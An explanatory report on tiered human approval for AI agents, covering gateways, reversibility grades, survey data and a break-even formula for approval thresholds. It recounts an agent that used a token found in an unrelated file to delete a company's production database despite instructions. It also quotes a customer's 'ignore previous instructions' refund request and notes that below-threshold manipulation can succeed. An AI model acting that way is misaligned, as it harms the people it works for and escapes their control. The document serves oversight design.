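# Approval thresholds for AI agents: tiers by reversibility and amount of money

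## How tiered approval works and how common it is

Under tiered approval, a company sorts the actions its AI agent can take into tiers, letting the agent carry out minor ones alone but requiring an employee's consent before serious ones. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act in other systems, for example to issue a refund or delete a record. An action's tier usually depends on how much money it moves and how reversible it is, meaning how fully and quickly someone can undo its effect, and at what cost. Tiered approval is a compromise between having a person approve every action, which leaves the agent saving little work, and having nobody approve any, in which case the first sign of a mistake may be a complaint or missing money.

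### One refund, from message to payment

Suppose a retailer has an agent that issues 20,000 refunds a month. A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The agent runs on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model reads her message along with the staff's written instructions, which include the returns policy. It doesn't have the purchase date or price, so it sends the order database a tool call, which is a request for another system to do or fetch something. The database returns a record showing that the purchase is within the returns period, so the model produces a second tool call, addressed to the payment system, with the order number, card and amount.

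A gateway, which is conventional software, sits between the agent and the payment system and checks each call against the tier rules before passing it on. A tier is a class of actions that share one rule, and the usual rules are to act alone, to act and notify someone, to wait for approval, or never to act. Order lookups are in the act-alone tier, so the gateway passed on the first call at once. For a refund, the gateway compares the amount with the approval threshold, above which an action needs a person's approval. If the kettle cost less than the threshold, the payment system issues the refund and no employee sees it. If it cost more, the gateway holds the call and adds a request to a queue, and the customer waits until an employee has read the customer's message and the agent's proposal and approved or refused the refund.

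Telling the agent in its written instructions to ask before making a large refund would be a weaker control than the retailer's gateway, because the model also reads the customer's message. In an example from OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a customer tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a page of advice for Amazon's cloud customers, places the tier check at the gateway, where it takes effect before the agent can act. The gateway compares the requested refund with the threshold, and nothing in a customer's message can change that comparison. But a customer who persuades the agent to request a refund just below the threshold will still get it.

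### Older limits on delegated authority

Companies set signing limits for employees long before they had AI agents. A store manager may approve purchases up to a set sum, a regional manager may approve larger ones, and the largest go to a finance director. Banks and accounts departments also have one person enter a payment and another check and release it, so that no employee can send money alone. Bankers call this maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle. Tiered approval combines the two practices. The threshold is the agent's signing limit, and above it the agent enters the payment and an employee checks and releases it.

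The analogy is imperfect because an employee with a signing limit can lose her job for misusing it and can handle only so many payments in a day, and neither restraint applies to the agent. If the agent misreads a clause of the returns policy, it may misread it the same way for every customer who writes in, and each of those refunds can fall within its limit.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces graded levels of automation to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For agents, it adopts a newer scale by Feng and colleagues, whose five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent involves the user only in specified risky situations, which is tiered approval.

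### Who recommends tiers, and on what criteria

OpenAI advises companies to rate each tool an agent can use as low, medium or high risk, based on whether the tool can change data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs, and what financial impact it has. A high rating can then trigger an automatic check or a handover to a person. OpenAI also recommends human oversight for sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments. It advises keeping this oversight until confidence in the agent's reliability grows.

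AWS uses three tiers. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions autonomously. Medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator receives notice. High-risk or irreversible actions require explicit approval. Read literally, the last rule covers any irreversible action, even if it is low-risk. An agent would need approval to send a routine delivery notice, because nobody can recall an email once a customer has read it. A company that follows AWS's advice therefore has to decide how much irreversibility it will tolerate in trivial matters.

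The most detailed official guidance comes from Singapore. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version in January 2026 (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published the current version, 1.5, in May after more than 60 companies had sent comments (*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework separates the impact of a failure from its likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the field of use tolerates, the agent's access to sensitive data and external systems, the scope of its actions, and how reversible they are. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to untrusted outside data, and reliance on an outside supplier whose product the company cannot inspect.

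IMDA then lists when a person should approve an agent's actions. Two of the cases, high-stakes actions and irreversible ones, match the advice of OpenAI and AWS. IMDA adds atypical behaviour, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median, and limits that users set for themselves, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. Checking for atypical behaviour can catch problems that a threshold based on amount would miss, such as a fifth small refund to the same customer in a week.

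IMDA names "making payments" among the irreversible actions that call for approval, but when it describes how far people may step back from an agent, its example requires approval only for a payment "above a predefined amount". The invented retailer would send all 20,000 refunds to a person under the first rule, but only the large ones under the second. A company can reconcile the two only if it accepts that it will lose some small sums for good, and its approval threshold in effect sets how large each of those sums may be. OpenAI does not define a large refund, AWS does not tie high risk to an amount of money, and IMDA leaves the predefined amount to each organisation.

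In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore automation company, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. It first scored each type of ticket on the severity of a mistake, on reversibility, and on whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets, access requests and status inquiries, which make up 60% of tickets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve before it is carried out. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software. Dayos regards everything in the largest group as fully reversible, although wrongly granted access is reversible only if nobody has used it before the audit. The case study includes the savings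 on licences, $121,000 a year, but no error rate for any of the three groups.

One approval can also cover more than one action. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, reads files without approval. It needs approval to change a file, and that approval lasts for the session. Approval of a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can be permanent for that project or command. A company that says it requires approval for risky actions may therefore mean that someone approves each one, or that someone gave a single approval months ago.

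Neither OpenAI nor AWS reports a test that compares losses with and without tiered approval. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, include human oversight among ten principles for managing agents, but they caution that the practices and evidence behind these principles vary considerably in maturity. Recommendations for tiered approval rest mostly on analogy with older controls and on the experience of companies that have deployed agents. That is a reasonable starting point, but it gives a company little help in choosing between thresholds.

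### Rating the agent and rating the action

Some schemes assign a risk level to the agent as a whole. Liu and colleagues score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity, and "blast radius", the number of people a failure could affect. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or is fully autonomous. Otherwise, a single 2 makes it medium-risk, and it is low-risk only if every score is 1. The rules also refer to the average score, but it hardly affects the result because, in practice, the worst score determines the level.

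This method rates the retailer's agent as high-risk from the day it starts, because it can execute transactions, which scores 3 for authority to act. The agent stays high-risk however small its refunds are. The rating helps a manager decide whether to deploy the agent and whether to pay an outside firm to validate it, but it doesn't distinguish between individual refunds.

OpenAI's method of rating each tool comes closer, but a refund tool gets the same rating whether it refunds a kettle or a refrigerator. Only a rule that checks each call can apply a threshold. Such a rule misses harm that accumulates across calls, because it checks each call alone and each small refund looks harmless. Liu and colleagues score agents on this kind of harm. A company whose agent moves money needs to rate both the agent, to decide what it may be connected to, and each call, to decide whether it must wait for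 approval.

### How many agent actions involve a person

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or actions taken by agents, from the company's public API, through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. Claude itself classified each call from context, including the instructions and earlier conversation. Of these calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

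These numbers measure something looser than tiered approval. Restricted permissions count as a safeguard even if nobody approves anything, and human involvement can mean that a person wrote the message that started the work. When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's labels by hand, the labels of no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labeled a person as involved when there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

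The 73% also has an error in the other direction, because Anthropic sees the call that Claude produces but not what the customer's own systems do with it afterwards. The gateway in the refund example acts after Claude produces the call, so a retailer that held every large refund for approval could look to Anthropic like one with no human review. The 73% is therefore too high as a count of calls that a person steered, but it may also miss many of the approvals that matter most here.

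The 0.8% figure has to be read just as carefully, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. Anthropic sampled calls rather than deployments, so this work weighs heavily in the total. Customer service, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. The retailer's agent makes one lookup and one payment for a typical customer, so if payments count as irreversible, half of its calls are irreversible. The researchers also could not link calls into longer sequences, so they would have missed a series of individually harmless steps that together caused harm. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests rather than real actions, and the whole sample comes from one provider between late 2025 and early 2026. The figures support the conclusion that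 most of what agents built on Claude were doing at the time was low-risk, but a retailer cannot tell from them how much of its own agent's work is.

### How many companies require approval

Surveys about companies' rules come closer to the question, but respondents may not know how the systems actually behave. The most direct survey on thresholds comes from Zapier, which sells workflow automation, including a feature that pauses a workflow until a person approves. Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, reports the answers of 518 American executives in July 2026, all at companies with at least 100 employees and a written AI governance policy. Of these, 52% said their companies bring in human approval depending on whether an action can be undone, and 49% said theirs set thresholds by dollar value or business impact. The shares among companies in general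 are probably lower, because the survey left out companies without a policy. The share with an actual dollar threshold is lower still, because the second answer combines dollar value with business impact.

Zapier also found that 79% of the executives would let AI update a customer record without telling them first, and 60% would let it approve a budget item under $1,000. Gillespie concludes that most executives want a person involved once the budget is at stake, but the 60% figure is evidence against this, at least for sums that small.

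Two other surveys asked about oversight more broadly. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields worldwide. JumpCloud, which sells identity and access controls for agents, asked specifically about high-risk actions (*New Study*, 2026). Writing for JumpCloud, Krishna (2026) describes these in *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* as actions inside critical databases, live production systems and communication platforms.

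| Survey | Subject | A person approves first | No human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie | AI-powered work in general | 55% for most or all actions; a further 30% for high-stakes actions only | 15% |
| ISACA | AI-generated actions | 36% for most actions | Not given; 20% did not know how people oversee AI decisions |
| JumpCloud | High-risk actions | 25% | 26% |

In Gillespie's figures, 85% of companies in total have a person approve at least the high-stakes actions, while JumpCloud puts the figure for high-risk actions at 25%. Part of the gap comes from who answered. Zapier surveyed executives at companies with a policy, and JumpCloud surveyed IT leaders. The answer options probably matter more. According to Krishna, the most common arrangement in JumpCloud's survey, at 44%, was automated review after the fact. Zapier's four categories don't include that option, and an executive whose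 company works that way may well have picked "high-stakes only". Zapier and JumpCloud also both sell products meant to fix missing oversight. ISACA doesn't sell an approval product, and its figure of 36% falls between the other two, but it concerns most AI actions and doesn't show what companies do about the few dangerous ones. The surveys establish only that many companies require approval for serious actions and many do not, and any single percentage mostly reflects how the question was worded.

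Only JumpCloud reports a trend. It found that the share of companies requiring human review before high-risk actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months, while the share allowing full autonomy rose from 11% to 26%. For the previous edition, *When It Comes To AI, Are You Ready?* (2026), a research firm surveyed 825 IT leaders in the United States and Britain, at organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees, in September 2025. The July announcement gives no sample size for the new survey, so a change in respondents could have produced some of the drop, but a fall of fifteen points is large enough that some of it is probably real.

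Consultants' surveys suggest that companies are moving away from approving each action. In KPMG's second-quarter survey (2026), 52% of respondents said their top way of limiting the risks of agents was to have a person validate outputs without overseeing each action, and 49% had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not decide alone. Deloitte estimates that about 80% of the organisations it surveyed lack mature governance of agents. Its definition of mature governance includes clear boundaries between decisions an agent may take and decisions that need approval, but also monitoring and audit trails, so some of the 80% may have good thresholds but poor records.

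These counts leave three questions open. How should a company set its tiers, given that the published advice names criteria but no amounts? Do the tiers still work when thousands of requests arrive and the people answering them have other work to do? How much do the refunds that no employee sees cost in total?

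## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

OpenAI, AWS and IMDA all tell companies to consider whether an action is reversible, but the answer is rarely yes or no. An employee can restore a deleted file today but perhaps not next month, and a bank may recover a mistaken transfer only if the recipient still has the money. A company therefore has to grade its agent's actions by how reversible they are before it can set rules for them. Ideally, it grades each type of tool call separately, with help from someone who knows the system that carries out the call.

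### Four questions about each action

1. Can the system restore the earlier state? Someone should have tried it, because an untested backup may be incomplete or may not load.
2. For how long? The answer matters only in comparison with the time the company takes to notice a mistake. A 48-hour window for restoring data would be little use to Dayos, which audits a sample of its agent's work every two weeks.
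3. At whose cost? Restoring a file takes an employee a minute. Getting money back can take hours, and some of the cost may fall on customers.
4. Has anyone outside the company already relied on the effect? If a customer has thrown away her old kettle because an email promised a new one, correcting the order record doesn't help her.

An action is restorable if the company can fully reverse it by itself, cheaply, and before an outsider relies on the effect. It is partly recoverable if reversing it depends on someone else's cooperation or would leave some of the loss in place. Anything worse is unrecoverable.

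The answers should describe what the company recovers in practice, which is often less than it could recover in principle. For example, a retailer may be entitled to reclaim a mistaken refund, but it won't try if that would cost more than the refund itself. The whole refund is then residual loss, which is the loss that remains after the company has tried every recovery worth trying. The best guide is the company's own accounts, which show how much of its past mistaken payments it recovered.

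### Six common actions

Editing a versioned file is the easiest case, because a version-control system such as Git keeps earlier versions that an employee can restore at any time. The edit can be undone unless saving the file also publishes it. If the file holds the prices on a live website, for example, customers may buy at the wrong price before anyone notices.

A deletion is graded as unrecoverable unless the company has a recent, tested backup that the account doing the deleting cannot also delete. With such a backup, the company loses only what changed since it was made.

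An email cannot be recalled once it reaches another company's mail server. The sender can hold outgoing mail for a few minutes or send a correction afterwards, but cannot make the customer forget the message. A delivery notice with the wrong hour is a nuisance, whereas a promise may cost the sender money. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, list among public cases of loss an $812 remedy after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares.

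Card refunds are partly recoverable on average, but close to unrecoverable when fraud is the cause. A retailer can sometimes cancel a refund before the payment processor sends the money on. After that, it has to ask the customer to return the money. Someone who received the same refund twice by accident may well agree, but someone who tricked the agent into paying will not.

This link between the cause of a loss and the chance of recovery can distort a company's loss estimates. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, simulated an agent handling customer operations. An attack made harmful actions more likely and lowered recoverability from 0.85 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 means nothing can be recovered. Multiplying the average likelihood, severity and reach of harm, as if they were unrelated, gave an expected financial loss of $838 per session. When the simulation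 let them worsen together, the expected loss was $1,775. The inputs were illustrative, so the dollar amounts are a poor guide to any real agent's losses. But a retailer that estimates recovery from its honest mistakes will also underestimate its losses.

A bank transfer is harder to reverse than a card refund. The sending bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but the recipient may refuse or may already have moved it. A company should therefore treat a completed transfer as unrecoverable. An employee can still cancel a transfer that is scheduled for tomorrow.

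Wrongly giving a customer access is harder to undo than wrongly removing it. If the agent locks a customer out by mistake, an administrator can restore the account in seconds, and the loss is whatever the customer could not do in the meantime. The administrator can withdraw mistakenly granted access just as fast, but cannot take back what the person read or copied. The access log usually shows whether they read or copied anything, so a company that keeps no log should treat every wrongly granted permission as unrecoverable.

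### How PocketOS lost its database

A deletion at PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies, shows how two wrong assumptions about reversibility can combine. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026. Both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts.

According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. In Crane's account, as quoted in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway. The volume held the production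 database, which customers were using. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane hadn't known that it could also delete volumes.

PocketOS had backups, but Railway kept them in the same volume as the database, and its documentation noted that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The backups would have protected the company against a corrupted table or a bad update, but one command could delete them along with the database. When grading the deletion, it was more useful to ask whether the same token could also delete the backups, because anyone who asked only whether backups existed would have called the deletion restorable.

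The other mistake concerned the test system. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the volume was shared with other environments. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what produced its action. But a command issued during work on a test system did destroy live data, so "it's only staging" was no basis for a low grade.

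According to Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, whether a deletion could be undone depended on how it was requested. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. A deletion requested through the API, the interface for software, took effect immediately and could not be undone. A company that had tested deletion only through the dashboard would have wrongly concluded that its agent's API deletions could be undone too.

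More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. His newest usable backup was three months old, and Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes him saying that three months of reservations were gone. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says all the data came back. The deletion should still be graded as unrecoverable, because nobody at PocketOS could have counted on the recovery, and a rental company with a customer at the desk could not wait for it.

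### Two published gradings

Two groups have published general scales. To price insurance for agents, Xu and colleagues gave each type of action an irreversibility score from 0 for reading to 1 for a permanent deletion. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), a group of financial-services specialists, sorted actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating further agents. Their lead author was formerly the acting head of the agency that supervises America's national banks. The table compares both sets of grades with the answers to the four questions.

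| Action | Grade from the four questions | Xu and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a versioned file | Restorable | 0.10 | Reversible |
| Delete, with a separate backup | Restorable if the backup is recent | 0.70 | No class for deletion |
| Delete, without one | Unrecoverable | 1.00 | No class for deletion |
| Send an email | Unrecoverable | 0.80 | Hard to reverse |
| Refund a card | Partly recoverable | 0.90, as a committed transaction | Irreversible, as moving funds |
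| Send a bank transfer | Unrecoverable | 0.90 | Irreversible |
| Grant a customer access | Unrecoverable once used | No score for access | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |

Both scales rate edits as mild and payments as serious, but each omits an action that the other rates as serious. Hsu and colleagues have no class for deleting data, the action that hurt PocketOS. Xu and colleagues have no score for changing permissions. Their closest entry, at only 0.25, is an idempotent API call, which has the same effect however often the agent repeats it. Granting a permission is usually idempotent, so a company that applied the scores mechanically would rank it as safer than sending an email.

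Some of the scores also seem to mix reversibility with severity. Writing to an unversioned file may permanently erase the old contents, yet it scores 0.60, while deleting something with a restore path scores 0.70. This order makes sense only if deletions tend to destroy more. A company that also sorts actions by amount of money would then count severity twice.

Both schemes handle reads poorly. Xu and colleagues multiply every other risk factor by the irreversibility score, so a read always counts as zero loss, however sensitive the data. Yet when they matched 10,037 public security incidents to types of loss, 93.1% involved exposure of private or secret data. Those incidents come from a database of security breaches and don't show how often agents leak data, but they do show that disclosure can be the whole loss. Hsu and colleagues set leaks aside in a footnote and instead label each agent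 separately with the sensitivity of the data it can reach. The retailer's order lookups can stay in the act-alone tier as long as the gateway limits each lookup to the customer who wrote in.

Both scales leave room for context. Xu and colleagues tell companies to override their scores where backups, transaction logs or approval steps change what can be undone. Their worked example is a coding agent that repairs a date-handling fault and then runs a migration, a bulk change to a database, on live records without a trial run. They calculate the risk of an action in coding work as

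risk = irreversibility × (0.35 × reach + 0.25 × uncertainty + 0.15 × timing + 0.25 × attribution)

where attribution is how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused the loss. For the migration, the factors in brackets are about 0.70, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90, which add up to 0.69 once weighted. Irreversibility is 0.90, so the risk is 0.62. If the database could have rolled the change back, the published default of 0.20 would have brought the risk down to 0.14, with the same command and the same data.

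The stakes also vary by customer. Xu and colleagues assume that the exposed assets average $2,000 for a customer whose agent mostly looks things up and $250,000 for one whose agent runs financial operations. The same deletion command can belong in three tiers, depending on what it deletes. The agent can delete a temporary file on its own. It can delete a test volume that somebody has confirmed is separate and notify an engineer. It should not be able to delete the live customer database at all.

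Neither scale has had much testing. Xu and colleagues had a second expert check 300 labelled records of agent work, who accepted 295 unchanged. All 300 came from coding, so the check is weak evidence about refunds or emails, and the expert was reviewing suggested answers rather than grading from scratch. In another test, removing irreversibility from the formula cut its rank correlation with the true risk of failure from 0.95 to 0.75, more than removing any other factor. But the data were synthetic, and the researchers had used the risk of failure to generate the irreversibility values. On 5,000 real coding runs, the full score separated failures from successes only modestly (0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

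Hsu and colleagues' paper is a working draft from September 2026, circulated for comment. They plan to first check whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words, and they list consistency between reviewers as an open question. Both scales are useful as checklists of actions a company might forget. Neither paper measured how often companies recover an email, a payment or a deleted record, so the scores shouldn't replace a company's own answers.

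### A rule for each combination

If a company sorted actions only by whether they can be undone, an employee would have to approve every delivery notice, since a sent notice can't be recalled. Sorting only by amount would treat a draft price list like a bank transfer, even though the draft can still be changed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that uses both reversibility and amount. It blocks some actions, allows others automatically and sends the rest to a person. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions and that very fine ones are a burden to maintain. Three grades of reversibility and three sizes of loss are enough for most companies to start with. The amount is the most that one wrong action could cost if the company recovered nothing. For a deletion, it includes lost business and the cost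 of rebuilding the data.

| | Small amount | Large amount | More than the company could bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Act alone | Act and notify | Wait for approval |
| Partly recoverable | Act alone | Wait for approval | Never act |
| Unrecoverable | Act and notify | Wait for approval | Never act |

The approval threshold is the point at which a row changes to "wait for approval", so the hypothetical retailer's agent has a higher threshold for restorable actions than for refunds. The cutoff for "small" depends on what a review costs and how often the agent is wrong.

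Notices serve a different purpose in each of the two cells that require them. After a large restorable change, such as editing the price of every product in an unpublished catalogue, someone has to read the notice while the change can still be undone. A 48-hour window that opens on Friday evening may close before anyone reads it. After a small unrecoverable action, such as sending a routine delivery email, a daily summary is enough, because the employee only needs it to stop the agent from sending more emails, since the one already sent cannot be recalled.

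Even an action graded as restorable needs approval if the amount is more than the company could afford to lose, because the grade may be wrong. A PocketOS engineer who trusted the backups might have graded the deletion as restorable. An approver who asked where the backups were could have caught the error.

For the same reason, when the gateway cannot determine what a call will affect, it should apply the worse grade. A request to delete a volume by its ID doesn't show whether the volume is for testing or live, so someone has to keep a list of which volumes are which. New tools should be graded unrecoverable until a person has answered the four questions about them.

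### When to withhold the permission

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, argue that only prevention works against some losses. This is a reason to have "never act" cells rather than rely on a careful approver. They divide harm into a recoverable part, which review and recovery measures can reduce, and an irreversible, catastrophic part. A company can reduce the catastrophic part only by making the action impossible, for example by never giving the agent an account that can perform it.

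A limit on acceptable loss also limits how often catastrophes can happen. Suppose the company wants the average loss across its worst 1% of sessions to stay below $2,500, and a catastrophe costs at least $50,000. If one session in 2,000 ends in catastrophe, those sessions make up a twentieth of the worst 1% and alone raise its average loss to at least $2,500. Catastrophes must be rarer than that to stay within the limit, however well the company recovers from its other mistakes.

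A less demanding limit can hide the problem. In the simulation without controls, only 1% of sessions lost more than about $17,000, but the average loss within that 1% was about $166,000. As Nagaraj and Lee strengthened review and recovery, the first figure fell below $2,500 but the second never did, so a company that looked only at the first would have concluded that its agent was safe.

The formal version of the argument proves less than it appears to. Nagaraj and Lee assume that review has no effect on irreversible actions, and it follows almost at once that review cannot replace prevention. The assumption fits an audit that finds a mistaken transfer a week later, but not an approver who refuses the transfer while the gateway is still holding it. In Nagaraj and Lee's own simulation, review before the action blocks 90% of the harmful actions that reviewers examine, including the irreversible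 ones.

The argument about volume still holds, because an approval step that misses a fixed share of dangerous requests will let more of them through as requests increase. Reviewers in the simulation could examine only a limited number of actions and missed some of the dangerous ones they examined, so at best about 6.6 sessions in 10,000 still ended in catastrophe. At that rate, a million sessions a year would mean about 660 irreversible losses. This is not a forecast, because the rate depends on assumed inputs, including an attack in 3% of sessions.

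At low volume, the case for the "never act" rule depends on the size of the loss. At the same rate, 100 sessions a year would produce a catastrophe about once in 15 years. Many companies would accept that risk for a loss of $50,000, but not for a loss that would close them. Xu and colleagues recommend intervening whenever the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of the intervention. This works for refunds because good and bad months average out, but a bankrupt company has no later months to make up the loss. The "never act" rule is therefore strongest where the loss would be unrecoverable and would close the company, and weaker where the company would survive it.

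Withholding a permission has drawbacks too. If the action is necessary, an employee will have to do it, and employees can also delete the wrong database by mistake. The company gains only if the employee works more slowly, checks more or faces fewer attempts at manipulation than the agent would. That is likely for a deletion done twice a year, but less likely for one done fifty times a day.

The permission must also be withheld on every route the agent can use. PocketOS had instructed its agent not to run destructive commands unless asked, but the agent deleted the volume anyway with a token it found in a file. Removing deletion from the agent's list of tools would not have helped, because the token worked directly against Railway's systems. To prevent the deletion, PocketOS would have needed to limit the token to web domains or keep it out of the agent's reach.

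Sometimes a company can make an action reversible instead of forbidding it. After the incident, Railway made deletions through its API wait 48 hours before becoming permanent, as deletions through the dashboard already did. An agent that found the same token today could still take the database offline, but PocketOS would have two days to restore it.

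## Setting the amount that requires approval

A review takes an employee's time, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more money on average than that time costs. Reviewing a $10 refund cannot save as much as the review costs, but reviewing a $5,000 refund usually will. A company can set its approval threshold at the break-even amount between the two, where the average saving equals the cost of a review. Calculating that amount takes four numbers: the cost of a review, how often the agent is wrong, the share of wrong actions a reviewer stops, and the share of the money the company would have recovered anyway.

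### The break-even amount

Suppose 2% of the refunds that the retailer's agent requests are wrong, meaning the customer is not entitled to any of the money. An employee who reviews the requests stops 80% of the wrong ones (the catch rate). When the retailer pays a wrong refund, it later recovers 25% of the money on average. A review takes four minutes and the employee costs $60 an hour, so each review costs $4. The retailer and these figures are invented.

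Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 requests for refunds of $100 each. Twenty are wrong, and the reviewer stops 16 of them. The retailer would have lost $75 on each of the 16 after recovering the rest, so the reviews save $1,200, but they cost $4,000. If the refunds were $500 each, stopping the same 16 would save $6,000, which is $2,000 more than the reviews cost. The saving grows in proportion to the refund while the cost of reviewing stays the same, so the two are equal when refunds are about $333 each.

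For a single refund, the average saving from a review is

saving = amount × error rate × catch rate × share not recovered

Setting the saving equal to the cost of the review and solving for the amount gives

threshold = review cost ÷ (error rate × catch rate × share not recovered)

With the invented figures, that is $4 ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 × 0.75), or $4 ÷ 0.012, which is about $333. The 0.012 means a review saves 1.2 cents per dollar of the refund.

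Of the retailer's 20,000 refunds a month, 18,000 are below $333 and average $60. The other 2,000 average $600. Reviewing the larger refunds takes 133 hours, less than one full-time job, and costs $8,000 but saves $14,400. Reviewing the smaller ones would take another 1,200 hours and cost $72,000 but save only $12,960. The retailer therefore leaves the smaller refunds to the agent and accepts the losses from those that are wrong.

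The formula doesn't include the number of refunds. A retailer with ten times as many refunds would need ten times as many hours of review, but its threshold would still be $333.

### Changing one number at a time

| Change to the invented figures | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | $333 |
| The retailer recovers nothing | $250 |
| 1% of refunds are wrong | $667 |
| Reviewers catch 40% of wrong refunds | $667 |
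| A review takes eight minutes | $667 |

The $250 threshold suits a retailer whose wrong refunds are mostly fraud, because the retailer recovers little of that money. If the agent gave store credit instead, and the retailer could cancel 90% of the wrongly issued credit before anyone spent it, the threshold would be $2,500.

When the agent makes half as many mistakes, the threshold doubles, because the reviewer has to read twice as many requests to find each wrong one. The error rate also differs between groups of refunds, so one company can have several thresholds. If 10% of refunds to newly opened accounts were wrong, the retailer should review those above about $67.

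A lower catch rate raises the threshold. If reviewers become careless and stop only 40% of wrong refunds, the threshold rises to $667, so fewer refunds are reviewed even though reviewers are missing more mistakes. This happens because a careless review saves less money and is worth paying for only on a larger refund. But the formula treats the catch rate as fixed, and the retailer can change it. At 40%, reviewing the 2,000 large refunds costs $8,000 a month and saves only $7,200. At 80%, it saves $14,400, so the retailer could spend up to $7.20 on each review and still break even. If reviewers are careless because they are rushed, giving them six or seven minutes for each request may be better than raising the threshold. A company whose catch rate has fallen, as it may when requests pile up, should try to improve the reviews before it recalculates the threshold.

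The threshold is only as accurate as the numbers used to calculate it. If the retailer checked a random sample of 500 past refunds and found ten wrong, its best estimate of the error rate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3.6%. The threshold would be $667 at the low end of that range and $185 at the high end.

A small error in the threshold costs little. Suppose the right threshold is $333 and the retailer uses $250. It will then review some refunds unnecessarily. Reviewing a $290 refund, for example, costs $4 and saves $3.48, a loss of 52 cents. The retailer can therefore round the threshold to $300 or $350 without much harm. But a very low threshold is more expensive than it looks, because smaller refunds are far more common and the loss on each unnecessary review is larger, at $3.28 for a $60 refund.

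### What the formula leaves out

A customer whose refund is waiting for review may write again to ask where it is, or shop elsewhere next time. If the wait costs the retailer $2 on average, a review costs $6 in total, and the threshold rises to $500.

Reviewers also refuse refunds that customers are owed. If they refuse 2% of correct requests, and each refusal costs the retailer $50 in complaints and lost business, the average cost of a review rises by about $1 and the threshold rises from $333 to about $415. The agent makes this mistake too, but an approval threshold can't catch it because the agent never sends the payment system a request that the gateway could hold.

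The formula also works poorly for rare, very large losses, because it gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million the same weight as a certain loss of $1,000. Actions that could put the company out of business belong under the "never act" rule instead.

Clustered mistakes cause a different problem. If the agent were wrong 0.5% of the time for eleven months, then misread a new returns policy and were wrong 18.5% of the time in the twelfth, its average error rate would still be 2%. But the right threshold would be $1,333 in the quiet months and $36 in the bad one, so a threshold of $333 would be wrong all year. Clustering also makes the formula undervalue some reviews, because it counts only the refund that the reviewer stopped. An employee who sees the same mistake in three requests can correct the agent's instructions and prevent hundreds more, including small ones that nobody would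 have reviewed.

Some harm has no obvious dollar value. An agent might ask customers with foreign names for more proof of purchase, or mention one customer's order to another. Placing these actions in a tier by rule, whatever the amount, is more sensible than inventing a dollar value for the harm, because the formula's result would be no better than the invented value.

Delays while waiting for approval and wrongful refusals are reasons to raise the threshold, while mistakes that occur in clusters and harm that hasn't been given a monetary value are reasons to review more than the formula suggests. The break-even amount is a good initial threshold for routine payments, but it is unsuitable for almost any other action.

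### How companies choose their amounts

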